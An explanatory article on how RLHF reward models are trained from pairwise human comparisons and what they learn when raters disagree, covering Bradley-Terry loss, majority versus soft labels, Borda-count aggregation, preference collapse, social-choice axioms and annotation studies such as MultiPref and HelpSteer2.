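# Whose preferences reward models encode when raters disagree

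## How a reward model is trained from pairwise choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their output. It suits tasks where nobody can write down the correct answer in advance, such as striking the right tone, and it is now one of several stages in training chat models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask people, called raters, to compare responses, and use those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It gives a response to a prompt a single number and is trained to predict which responses people prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

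Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues point out in *Beyond the Binary*, a December 2024 workshop paper, that a typical comparison comes from one rater, while public chatbots have hundreds of millions of users with differing tastes. This hardly matters when a question has one right answer, but when it has many, or when the two responses differ only in wording, one rater's choice may predict what users as a whole would choose little better than a coin toss.

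### One prompt from start to finish

"Write a metaphor about time" is a multiple-answer prompt, one that has several correct or equally good responses. Such prompts are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4, and it labeled 26,070 of them open-ended. They also sampled 50 responses to the time prompt from each of 25 language models. The responses formed two clusters, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver.

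A language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different responses on different runs. Suppose two runs yield "Time is a river that carries us all downstream" (A) and "Time is a weaver, and our days are its thread" (B). The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair. Pairs often vary less than this. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined 2,150 responses from 43 models and found a river in 90.2 percent of them. A rater given two independent draws from that pool would see a river in both about 81 percent of the time.

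A rater reads two responses, A and B, and picks A. The training record holds the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. It has no field for how hesitant the rater was or which response another rater would have picked.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into one number, the reward. Developers score A and B separately and tie the two scores to the rater's choice through the Bradley-Terry model. This is the assumption that the chance of one response beating another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

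P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the reward gap, r(A) − r(B), matters. Adding 5 to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so a reward means nothing by itself. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the rater actually made.

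| Reward gap r(A) − r(B) | P(A beats B) | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.31 |

When the rater chose A, the loss keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's, but it never reaches zero. Training on a single record in which the rater preferred the river to the weaver would therefore always favour a wider gap between their scores. Contrary choices by other raters limit the gap, as do the thousands of other pairs that the same model has to fit. Developers also tend to make only one pass over the data, which Lambert describes as the most common guard against overfitting.

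The last step puts the reward to use. The language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. To keep the model from drifting into odd text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model departs from a frozen copy of itself, taken before this step. For a response y, the quantity to maximise is in outline

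r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the language model now gives to the response, π₀(y) is the frozen copy's probability, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

The size of the reward gap matters as well as its sign. At the optimum of this objective, the odds of A against B equal the frozen copy's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the two metaphors start out equally likely and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.41 makes the odds about 60 to 1. Real training runs may not reach that optimum, but a modest lean among raters can still lead the language model to choose the same option almost every time.

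### What a label can record

The natural yardstick for a reward model is the preference share: the fraction of a population that would choose the first response of a pair over the second. For n users, Padmakumar and colleagues define it as

preference share of A = (number of users who would choose A) / n

and they treat it as the quantity that a reward model ought to predict. If 60 percent of users would choose the river, the matching reward gap is 0.41. Developers cannot observe this share, since they do not know in advance what future users will prefer. They have labels instead, and a label can hold quite different things. Suppose ten raters judge the two metaphors and six choose the river:

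| Kind of label | Entry for this pair | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice | "River won" (or "weaver won", with a 40 percent chance) | The other nine raters |
| Majority vote | "River won" | The four who chose the weaver |
| Soft label | 0.6 for the river | How strongly anyone felt |
| Graded strength | "River slightly better", from one rater | What anyone else would choose |

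A hard label, such as one rater's choice or a majority vote, records which response won but not how many raters disagreed. A soft label records the share of the votes a response received. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from MultiPref, a public dataset in which four raters judge each pair. "Clearly better" and "slightly better" both count as one vote, and a tie gives half a vote to each side. If two raters preferred the first response, one called a tie and one preferred the second, the first response's soft label would be 2.5 out of 4, or 0.625.

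The preference share does not measure graded strength, which is how much better a rater finds one response than the other. The share is 1 if every rater finds the river slightly better, and 0.5 if half strongly prefer the river and half strongly prefer the weaver. Most developers collect strength on a scale but then discard it. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce such ratings to a chosen and a rejected response, though some teams have used the strength to set a margin, an amount subtracted from the reward gap in the training loss.

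The strength raters report does seem to carry some information about how firm a choice is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgements were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones. Ten people is a small sample, but the result makes a split vote harder to interpret. A probability of 0.60 could mean that six people in ten always prefer one response, or that each person would pick it six times in ten, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats the two cases alike. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) traces the problem to the usual pipeline's assumptions that each person holds a preference to begin with, that the rating task captures it, and that pooling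 the answers recovers a true signal when raters disagree.

### Four combinations of prompt and responses

A hard label fits some pairs worse than others. Padmakumar and colleagues sort pairs along two dimensions of subjectivity: whether the prompt has one correct answer or several, and whether the two responses differ noticeably or just paraphrase each other.

| | Distinguishable responses | Indistinguishable responses |
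|---|---|---|
| Single correct answer: "What's the capital of France?" | "Paris" / "London" | "Paris is the capital" / "The capital is Paris" |
| Multiple correct answers: "What's the best season of the year?" | "Fall" / "Summer" | "Fall" / "Autumn" |

Nearly everyone would choose Paris over London, so one rater's choice almost matches the preference share. The two sentences about Paris have the same content, so a rater who must pick one will choose on a stylistic whim, or perhaps by the order on the screen. The choice between "fall" and "summer" is a matter of taste. "Fall" and "autumn" name the same season, but Americans would mostly write the first and British readers the second, so the preference share could depend on the raters' mix of nationalities.

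A prompt asking for a metaphor about time has many good answers. Raters can tell a river metaphor from a weaver metaphor, but they may not be able to tell two versions of the river metaphor apart. Neither the number of good answers nor how distinguishable the two responses are determines what share of raters will prefer each one. If one metaphor is clumsy, raters may agree almost unanimously even though the prompt has many good answers. A pair is contested when raters split on it, and finding that out requires asking several raters.

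*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a reward model should give the preferred response a much higher reward when raters agree. If they disagree, it should reward both responses equally or give the favoured one only a small advantage.

### Raters, users and groups

"What people prefer" can refer to the raters a developer hired, the users the language model will serve, or a group within either. In an invented example, 80 percent of users belong to group X, where 70 percent would choose the river, and 20 percent belong to group Y, where 20 percent would. The river's preference share is then 0.60 among all users, 0.20 within group Y, and 0.70 among the raters if the developer happens to hire only from group X. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the matching reward gaps are 0.41, −1.39 and 0.85. A reward model that assigns each metaphor one number can produce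 only one of these gaps.

According to Lambert, professional workforces now generate the preference data for the most popular language models, and it is an open question whether their choices carry over to the eventual users. The choice of workforce can change the labels. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts on the same MultiPref pairs. The two groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six language models behind the responses in the same order, so a ranking of a few models can show no sign of such disagreement.

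A group's preferences can be lost even when the pool of raters is well chosen. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research in which majority voting under-represented sociodemographic groups. In the invented example, the river wins a majority vote of all users, and the resulting label doesn't show that four-fifths of group Y would have chosen the weaver.

### What developers do with several raters

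When several raters judge the same pair, the standard procedure is to take the majority vote, as Zhang and colleagues note. They test an alternative that keeps each rater's label as a separate training example, so a pair with a 3–2 split appears three times with one winner and twice with the other.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, document a more elaborate procedure, which they used at the chipmaker NVIDIA for a public dataset of over 40,000 pairs. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part. The science pairs went to people with relevant degrees and the programming pairs to people with experience in software engineering. Three to five raters judged each pair on a scale from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better), with no zero. The team then

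- discarded any pair for which at least one rater found neither response valid;
- kept the three scores that agreed most with each other;
- dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than 2 points;
- averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number.

Pairs that round to zero stay in the published dataset, but the team leaves them out when training reward models.

Suppose five raters apply this scale to the metaphors, with the river as response 1, and give −2, −1, −1, 1 and 2. Three prefer the river and two prefer the weaver. The three scores closest together, −2, −1 and −1, have a mean of −1.33, so the pair enters the dataset as "river slightly better", with neither vote for the weaver counted. Wang and colleagues drop pairs with large disagreement because they take it as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. They also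 report very high agreement between raters and credit it partly to this filtering, so the figure is a poor guide to how often the original raters agreed.

This kind of filtering may be unnecessary if the aim is only to predict winners. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a commercial chat system, compared three training sets built from pairs that three raters had each labeled. The first contained only the pairs on which all three agreed, the second kept every label, including conflicting ones, and the third used one randomly chosen rater's label. Models trained on the second and third sets still performed well on the stricter multi-review test. This is decent evidence that a reward model can learn the usual winner from messy labels. But the test measured accuracy, which is the same whether a reward model gives the river a 0.90 or a 0.60 chance of winning.

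Outsiders can seldom calculate the preference shares behind published labels. *Whose Gold?* tried to extend its comparison beyond MultiPref and found that few datasets with several raters per pair keep the individual raters' labels.

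## Theory: what a single score learns when raters disagree

Given enough votes on the same pair, the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the preference share exactly. Take the river and weaver metaphors again, write p for the fraction of raters who choose the river and g for the reward gap in its favour. With a large number of independent votes on this one pair, the average loss is

L(g) = −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(g))

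The slope of this curve is σ(g) − p. It is negative when the model's probability for the river is below p and positive when that probability is above p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. If 60 percent of raters choose the river, the best gap is 0.41, and further training on the same votes does not widen it.

Hard labels preserve the 60/40 split if each judgement is kept as a separate record. Six records for the river and four for the weaver average out to the same loss as one soft label of 0.6. If a developer takes a majority vote first, p = 0.6 becomes p = 1, and the loss then favours an ever wider gap between the two scores, as it does with a single record. The vote would also turn a 51/49 split or a 99/1 split into p = 1.

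Small panels soften the effect. Suppose a dataset holds many similar pairs, raters split 60/40 on each, and a fresh panel votes on every one. The binomial formula gives the fraction of majority labels that favour the more popular response:

| Raters per pair | Majority labels for the more popular response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 25 | 85% |
| 101 | 98% |

A developer who pays for more raters but keeps only the majority vote moves the labels further from the share of raters who prefer each response. Using one rater per pair matches that share on average, though a single label gives very little information about any particular pair.

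Even a perfectly recovered share has limits. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* points out, a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap, so an evenly split vote looks the same as indifference. (Models that predict a spread of rewards try to separate these cases.)

### One label per pair

When a pair of responses has a single label, only other pairs can limit the gap between the two responses' scores. Other pairs affect this gap because a reward model computes its scores from features that many responses share.

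Suppose 1,000 prompts each ask for a metaphor about a different subject. Each prompt comes with one metaphor from nature and one from craftwork, a different rater judges each pair, and 600 raters pick nature. If the reward model can tell the responses apart only as "nature" and "craft", it has to use the same score gap for all 1,000 pairs, and the best gap is again 0.41. A model that can memorise individual pairs could give each one a wide gap in favour of the response its rater chose.

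The figure of 0.41 could come from either of two situations. Raters might split 60/40 on every pair, or they might agree unanimously on nature for 600 of the subjects and on craft for the other 400. In the second case, the correct gaps are all wide, and 400 of them favor craft. The labels look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs repeated votes on the same pair, or a reward model that learns which kind of metaphor suits each subject.

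Theory gives little help with this step. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, analyse one prompt at a time and explicitly set aside how preferences carry over from similar prompts. Much of the theory below makes the same simplification and assumes plentiful votes. Its results are best read as describing a reward model under favourable conditions, trained on data that few developers have.

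### Three responses and the Borda count

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two responses can match any split of rater preferences short of unanimity. With three responses, the rewards often can't match all three pairwise splits, because the model requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Real raters' preferences need not satisfy this.

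Let A be the river metaphor, B the weaver metaphor, and C a clumsier wording of the weaver. In an invented population, 60 percent of raters rank them A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, and A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. The odds of A over C are 1.5, but under the chain they should equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, which is 1.5 times infinity. No three rewards can reproduce these shares, so a trained model must get at least one of them wrong.

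Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out where the errors go. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, and the rater's identity is the obvious case. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled, anonymous votes ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of the vote that a response wins against the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which each ballot awards points by rank. The theorem requires that

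- the votes are unlimited in number;
- the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, so that every pair of responses comes up equally often;
- the reward model is free to give any response any score, with no constraint from shared features;
- the loss includes a penalty on large rewards, or else has a minimum without one.

The proof uses the same slope argument as the single pair. Leaving out the penalty, at the minimum each response a satisfies

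Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summed over all other responses c

where p(a, c) is the share of raters who prefer a to c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a against one rater per opponent, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Training matches these totals, and it matches the individual shares only if some set of rewards can do both.

| | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Borda total |
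|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (river) | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B (weaver) | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C (clumsy weaver) | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total and ranks first, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to it. Solving the three equations, with A's reward fixed at 0, gives B a reward of about 0.31 and C about −1.24. These rewards imply the following shares:

| Pair | Actual preference share | Share the reward model predicts |
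|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Every prediction is off by about 0.18, and the one for the river against the weaver is on the wrong side of 0.5. More votes would not reduce these errors, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number of them.

Without C, the river wins 60/40, so adding a response that nobody prefers to B has lifted B above A. This situation is not unusual, because developers draw candidate responses from language models, which often produce several versions of one idea.

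It is less clear whether B is a bad winner. No rater ranks B last, while 40 percent rank A last, and plenty of people would call B the better compromise. A stronger objection is that the developer never chose this rule and may not know it is being used. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that the Borda count rewards strategic voting. If just over a third of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would drop below 1.2 and A would win. Raters would need some idea of how others vote to try this.

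Real reward models violate the theorem's conditions, so Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran experiments. In a simulation, they numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1. Each alternative up to 0.8 was worth its number to everyone, while each one above 0.8 was worth twice its number to half the population and nothing to the other half. The learned scores tracked the Borda count closely and differed from the average value.

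They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, Meta's language model, on a public dataset in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. Because it was possible to tell from the prompts which criterion applied, the researchers first had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training, each paired with one safe and one harmful response.

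| Labels used in training | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The two criteria represent two groups of raters who want different things, and the pooled model falls between them. That fits the theorem, but most ways of averaging would also give an intermediate result, so the simulation is better evidence for the Borda count in particular.

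### The choice of pairs can change the winner

Now suppose the developer never asks anyone to compare B with C. The remaining votes are 60/40 for A over B and 60/40 for A over C, and a reward for A that is 0.41 higher than each of the others can match both exactly. The river ranks first, and B and C tie. The model therefore predicts an even split between the weaver and its clumsy version, although every rater prefers the weaver.

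The switch happens when the developer samples the pair B and C exactly one third as often as each of the other two pairs. At that point, A and B get the same reward. A's reward is higher below one third, and B's is higher above it. The sampling schedule therefore determines whether A or B scores higher, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

Gölz and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to pairs whose members are not drawn independently. They raise the same worry about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. The site deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often, and such choices can affect the ranking.

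### Strength of feeling

Votes also leave out how much each outcome matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Reading about it would inconvenience them only slightly, while a poorer student who never hears of the grant could lose a lot. A reward model trained on pooled votes would still give lower scores to responses that mention it.

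Collecting more anonymous votes cannot fix this in general, as an example with two responses shows. Suppose everyone values the first response at 0. In one population, half the people value the second at 3 and half at −1, so its average is 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50/50 when asked to choose, so any training method that sees only the votes will rank the responses the same way for both and be wrong about which has the higher average in at least one.

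The learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if individual valuations scatter around the average independently and in the same way for every response, given a mild condition on the shape of the scatter. This seems to describe careless or noisy rating fairly well, but not cases like Pell Grants, where one group's valuation differs sharply for one kind of content. Giving more weight to stronger preferences is also not always an improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the group with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous, and the Borda count tends to give such preferences less weight.

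### How optimisation enlarges a small majority

A reward model that has the share exactly right can still yield a language model that ignores the minority. The odds rule given earlier for two responses extends to any number: at the optimum, the probability of a response y is proportional to

π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ and β are as before. The following calculation assumes that the reward gap matches the preference share, that only two responses are in play, that the frozen copy produces them equally often, and that training actually reaches the optimum. The odds of the more popular response are then the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

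| Raters' split | Model's output at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51/49 | 52/48 | 60/40 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 69/31 | 98/2 |
| 70/30 | 70/30 | 84/16 | over 99.9 / under 0.1 |

At β = 1 the language model produces each metaphor in proportion to its support, while at β = 0.1 it almost never produces the weaver. These results are calculated rather than measured. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

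The same formula carries ranking errors into the language model's outputs. If the model starts out equally likely to produce the river, the weaver and the clumsy weaver, and its developer uses the rewards fitted earlier (0, 0.31 and −1.24) with β at 0.1, it will produce the weaver about 95 percent of the time, even though three raters in five would have preferred the river.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Training can include a penalty that keeps the language model close to a frozen copy of itself, made before it was aligned with people's preferences. Without this penalty, they point out, even a 51/49 split becomes 100/0, because the model learns to give only the highest-scoring response. But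 they mainly criticize the penalty itself, because it passes on the copy's biases even when the reward model is perfect.

Setting β to 1 isolates the effect. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the river, but the frozen copy, choosing between these two responses, writes it only 20 percent of the time. The trained model then writes it 27 percent of the time. If the frozen copy writes it 1 percent of the time, the trained model writes it only 1.5 percent of the time, even though most raters prefer it. So the term covers losses for any response the frozen copy rarely writes, popular or not.

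Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real frozen copies are by drawing two random responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller model. The copy's relative probability for one response over the other was very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's probabilities were much more evenly spread. They suspect that response length is the cause, since a model multiplies together a probability for each successive piece of text, and longer responses therefore tend to have far smaller probabilities. The finding is a little less alarming than it sounds because it concerns exact wordings. A model that hardly ever produces one particular sentence about a weaver may still write about weavers often, in other sentences.

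Their remedy replaces the penalty with a term that rewards variety, −log π(y). The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which reproduces the reward model's own preference probabilities. Applied directly, this badly degraded the text from OPT-1.3B. Its perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, was 2,344, against about 7 under standard training. Most possible strings are gibberish that the reward model has never learned to score, and the new term encouraged the language model to explore them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the term only to responses to which the frozen copy assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This version reduced the divergence between the language model's output and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Because the method matches the language model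 to the reward model, if the reward model has the population's shares wrong, the language model will reproduce the wrong shares more faithfully.

### Guarantees from social choice theory

Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and researchers in that field have asked which of its basic standards RLHF meets. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test two:

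- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one response to another, it should get the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rewards should produce that ranking.

Bradley-Terry training fails the second condition in the metaphor example. A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, so the ranking should be A, B, C, but training puts B first. It meets the first condition, since everyone prefers B to C and B scores higher. The Borda count always respects unanimity when a reward model can give any response any score.

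Ge and colleagues show that this protection disappears once scores have to come from shared features. They study linear rewards, where a response's score is a weighted sum of its fixed numerical features. The final layer of a reward model works like this if the rest of the network is frozen. With such rewards, Bradley-Terry training and a wide class of similar losses can fail both standards, even if every rater supplies a complete ranking.

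Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how a reward model can reverse a preference that all raters share. When raters disagree about a comparison, a wider gap between the two responses' scores increases the loss on the dissenting votes. Disputed comparisons therefore limit the size of the model's weights. Within that limit, training favors the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are those that are frequent or involve large differences in features. A comparison between two near-identical responses hardly affects the total loss, so the weights may rank them wrongly even though all raters agree.

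Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width from two upwards, under suitable limits on the size of their parameters. Changing the data is more promising. For linear rewards, they recover Pareto optimality under further assumptions in an idealised setting where comparisons point equally in all directions of the feature space and all have the same length. Majority consistency can fail even then. All of these failures are constructed examples, which establish that no guarantee exists. Finding out how often a working reward model scores a unanimously preferred response below the alternative would take an experiment.

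Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores majority consistency. In the metaphor example, it would give the order A, B, C, which training on separate votes fails to produce. Developers therefore have a reason to use majority labels if they want the majority's ranking, and to avoid them if they want the preference shares. Even with majority labels, the ranking can still violate a unanimous preference, because with linear rewards no rule that uses only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues construct a rule that meets both standards. It ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, within what the features allow, and never places a response above one that everyone prefers to it. They present the rule as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim that it would outperform existing methods.

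Gölz and colleagues study how much average user satisfaction RLHF can lose. They measure this with distortion, the average utility of the best permitted language model divided by that of the trained model, for the population that makes this ratio largest. They assume that each user gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and votes according to a personal Bradley-Terry model with sharpness k. If users pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1 percent of the time, k is about 4.6.

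Some loss is inevitable. With one vote per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.34 at k = 4.6. The proof hides one valuable response in the crowd. A small minority values it at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority mildly prefers everything else. With the groups in the right proportion, every pair splits 50/50, and no quantity of votes reveals which response is the special one.

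For RLHF without a penalty, the worst-case distortion is at most the square of that bound, or about 5.5. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially in k. In the construction behind this result, nearly all comparisons are between a response and a popular option c that the frozen copy almost never produces. Training fits the comparisons with c at the expense of the rare ones between a and b. Because the penalty keeps the language model from moving much towards c, it can effectively shift only between a and b, where the rewards are least reliable, and it ends up favoring the one with far lower average utility. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

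The exponential result depends on comparison data that differ greatly from the frozen copy's output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two distributions match. This case probably matters most in practice, since developers often collect comparisons on the model's own output.

### Whether a single model can avoid aggregating

A defender of RLHF can reply that all of this follows from serving everyone with one model. If raters want different things and the reward model has no information about who is asking, its scores have to combine their preferences somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that a score that depends only on the response "must somehow aggregate" over whatever the model does not observe. The complaint that RLHF combines preferences would apply equally to any replacement that also scores the response alone.

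The reply is sound but limited, and it narrows the dispute to which rule to use and who chooses it. Ge and colleagues trace the disagreement to what the votes are for. If raters are making noisy guesses at a common truth, such as whether a proof is valid, fitting one underlying score is a sensible way to cancel out their errors. If they hold different values, there is no such score to estimate, and the developer needs to defend the rule on other grounds.

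The balance is also less necessary than the reply makes it seem, because some hidden context can be revealed to the model. A chatbot given a student's family income can recommend the Pell Grant only to students who qualify. A language model can also give different responses on different runs, so it could produce the river on some and the weaver on others.

A developer could also put off the choice of rule by training a model to predict a preference share for each pair of responses, instead of a score for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the shares for all pairs are enough to compute the Borda count, and also rules that depend on head-to-head majorities. Nash learning from human feedback, an existing alternative to RLHF, works from pairwise shares. It looks for a mix of responses that no rival mix would beat in a vote. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest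 distortion any method can guarantee from one vote per user, with or without the penalty. That guarantee applies to average utility and doesn't ensure that each group gets a share of the output. For the three metaphors, with no penalty, Nash learning would always produce the river, which 40 percent of raters ranked last.

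## Annotation studies: how often raters disagree and about what

The theory assumes a split such as 60/40. To find out how common such splits are, Zhang and colleagues obtained and released the individual ratings behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had previously included only combined labels. Most of the prompts are open-ended requests that real people typed to chatbots.

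*ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref contains 10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts. Two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair. About a quarter of their judgements were ties. For HelpSteer2, a dataset from NVIDIA, about 1,000 crowdworkers in the United States scored responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale, with three to five people on each pair. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a clear one.

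Under their rule, a pair diverges if raters disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has a clear preference. For example, the pair diverges if the four verdicts on the two metaphors are "river clearly better", "river slightly better", "tie" and "weaver slightly better". It would not diverge if the first rater had said "river slightly better" instead.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
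|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with clear preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

MultiPref has more diverging pairs, but HelpSteer2 has more pairs on which raters clearly preferred opposite responses, so it is hard to say which group disagreed more.

The diverging rate also depends on how many people judge each pair. If 80 percent of a population would choose the river, three random raters will split 48 percent of the time, four will split 59 percent of the time, and ten will split 89 percent of the time. Small panels can also miss real disagreement. If a population divides 60/40 on a pair, four raters will still all agree about 16 percent of the time. The 39 percent figure therefore applies to panels of four and doesn't measure how evenly a larger population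 would divide on any one pair.

### What kappa measures

Kappa compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Zhang and colleagues use the quadratic weighted version, which penalises large differences much more than small ones:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two raters on the same pair) / (average squared difference if their labels were shuffled across pairs)

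A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In an invented example, two raters judge four pairs of responses on a scale from −2 (first response clearly better) to 2 (second clearly better). One gives 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the other gives 2, −1, 1 and −2. The squared differences are 0, 4, 4 and 0, with an average of 2. Shuffling the labels would give an average of 5, so kappa is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Kappa is fairly high even though the raters picked opposite winners on half the pairs, because they disagreed only where their preferences were slight.

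MultiPref's 0.268 means that the squared disagreement was 73 percent of what would be expected by chance, compared with 61 percent for HelpSteer2. Low values don't necessarily mean that raters were careless, since kappa also falls when most pairs contain two responses of similar quality, which gives raters little basis for agreeing on a preference.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report much higher agreement for the same project in *HelpSteer2*. Kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the first batch of ratings, 0.706 after they improved the process, and 0.791 after a final filter. These figures describe scores for single responses, while the 0.389 appears to describe preferences between two, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But a large part of the difference comes from cleaning, since Zhang and colleagues put back the ratings that the published dataset leaves out.

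Some of the cleaning probably removed disagreement caused by confusion. The NVIDIA team clarified how raters should judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions were unclear. Other steps raise agreement whatever caused the disagreement. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA also recruited two extra raters when the first three differed by more than 2 points, and kept only the three closest scores. The average of 3.41 raters per sample suggests that about a fifth of the samples went to five people. If five raters chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would agree, so keeping the three closest votes would always produce a unanimous panel.

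The contractor also removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others, which would exclude both careless raters and raters with unusual tastes. Filtering removed about half of all annotations in total. Wang, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that differences can come from "inherent subjectivity or individual preferences", and say they chose their final cut-off to balance noise against the amount of data they kept.

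### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories, grouped into four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
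| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate output and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. In one MultiPref example, the user asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift. The first response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, and the second says in 53 that it depends on the person. Neither is wrong, and the prompt doesn't indicate how long an answer the user wants. Earlier research had found that raters favour longer responses on average. Zhang and colleagues add that individuals often disagree about length, so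 a reward model that has learned the average preference will suit some of them badly.

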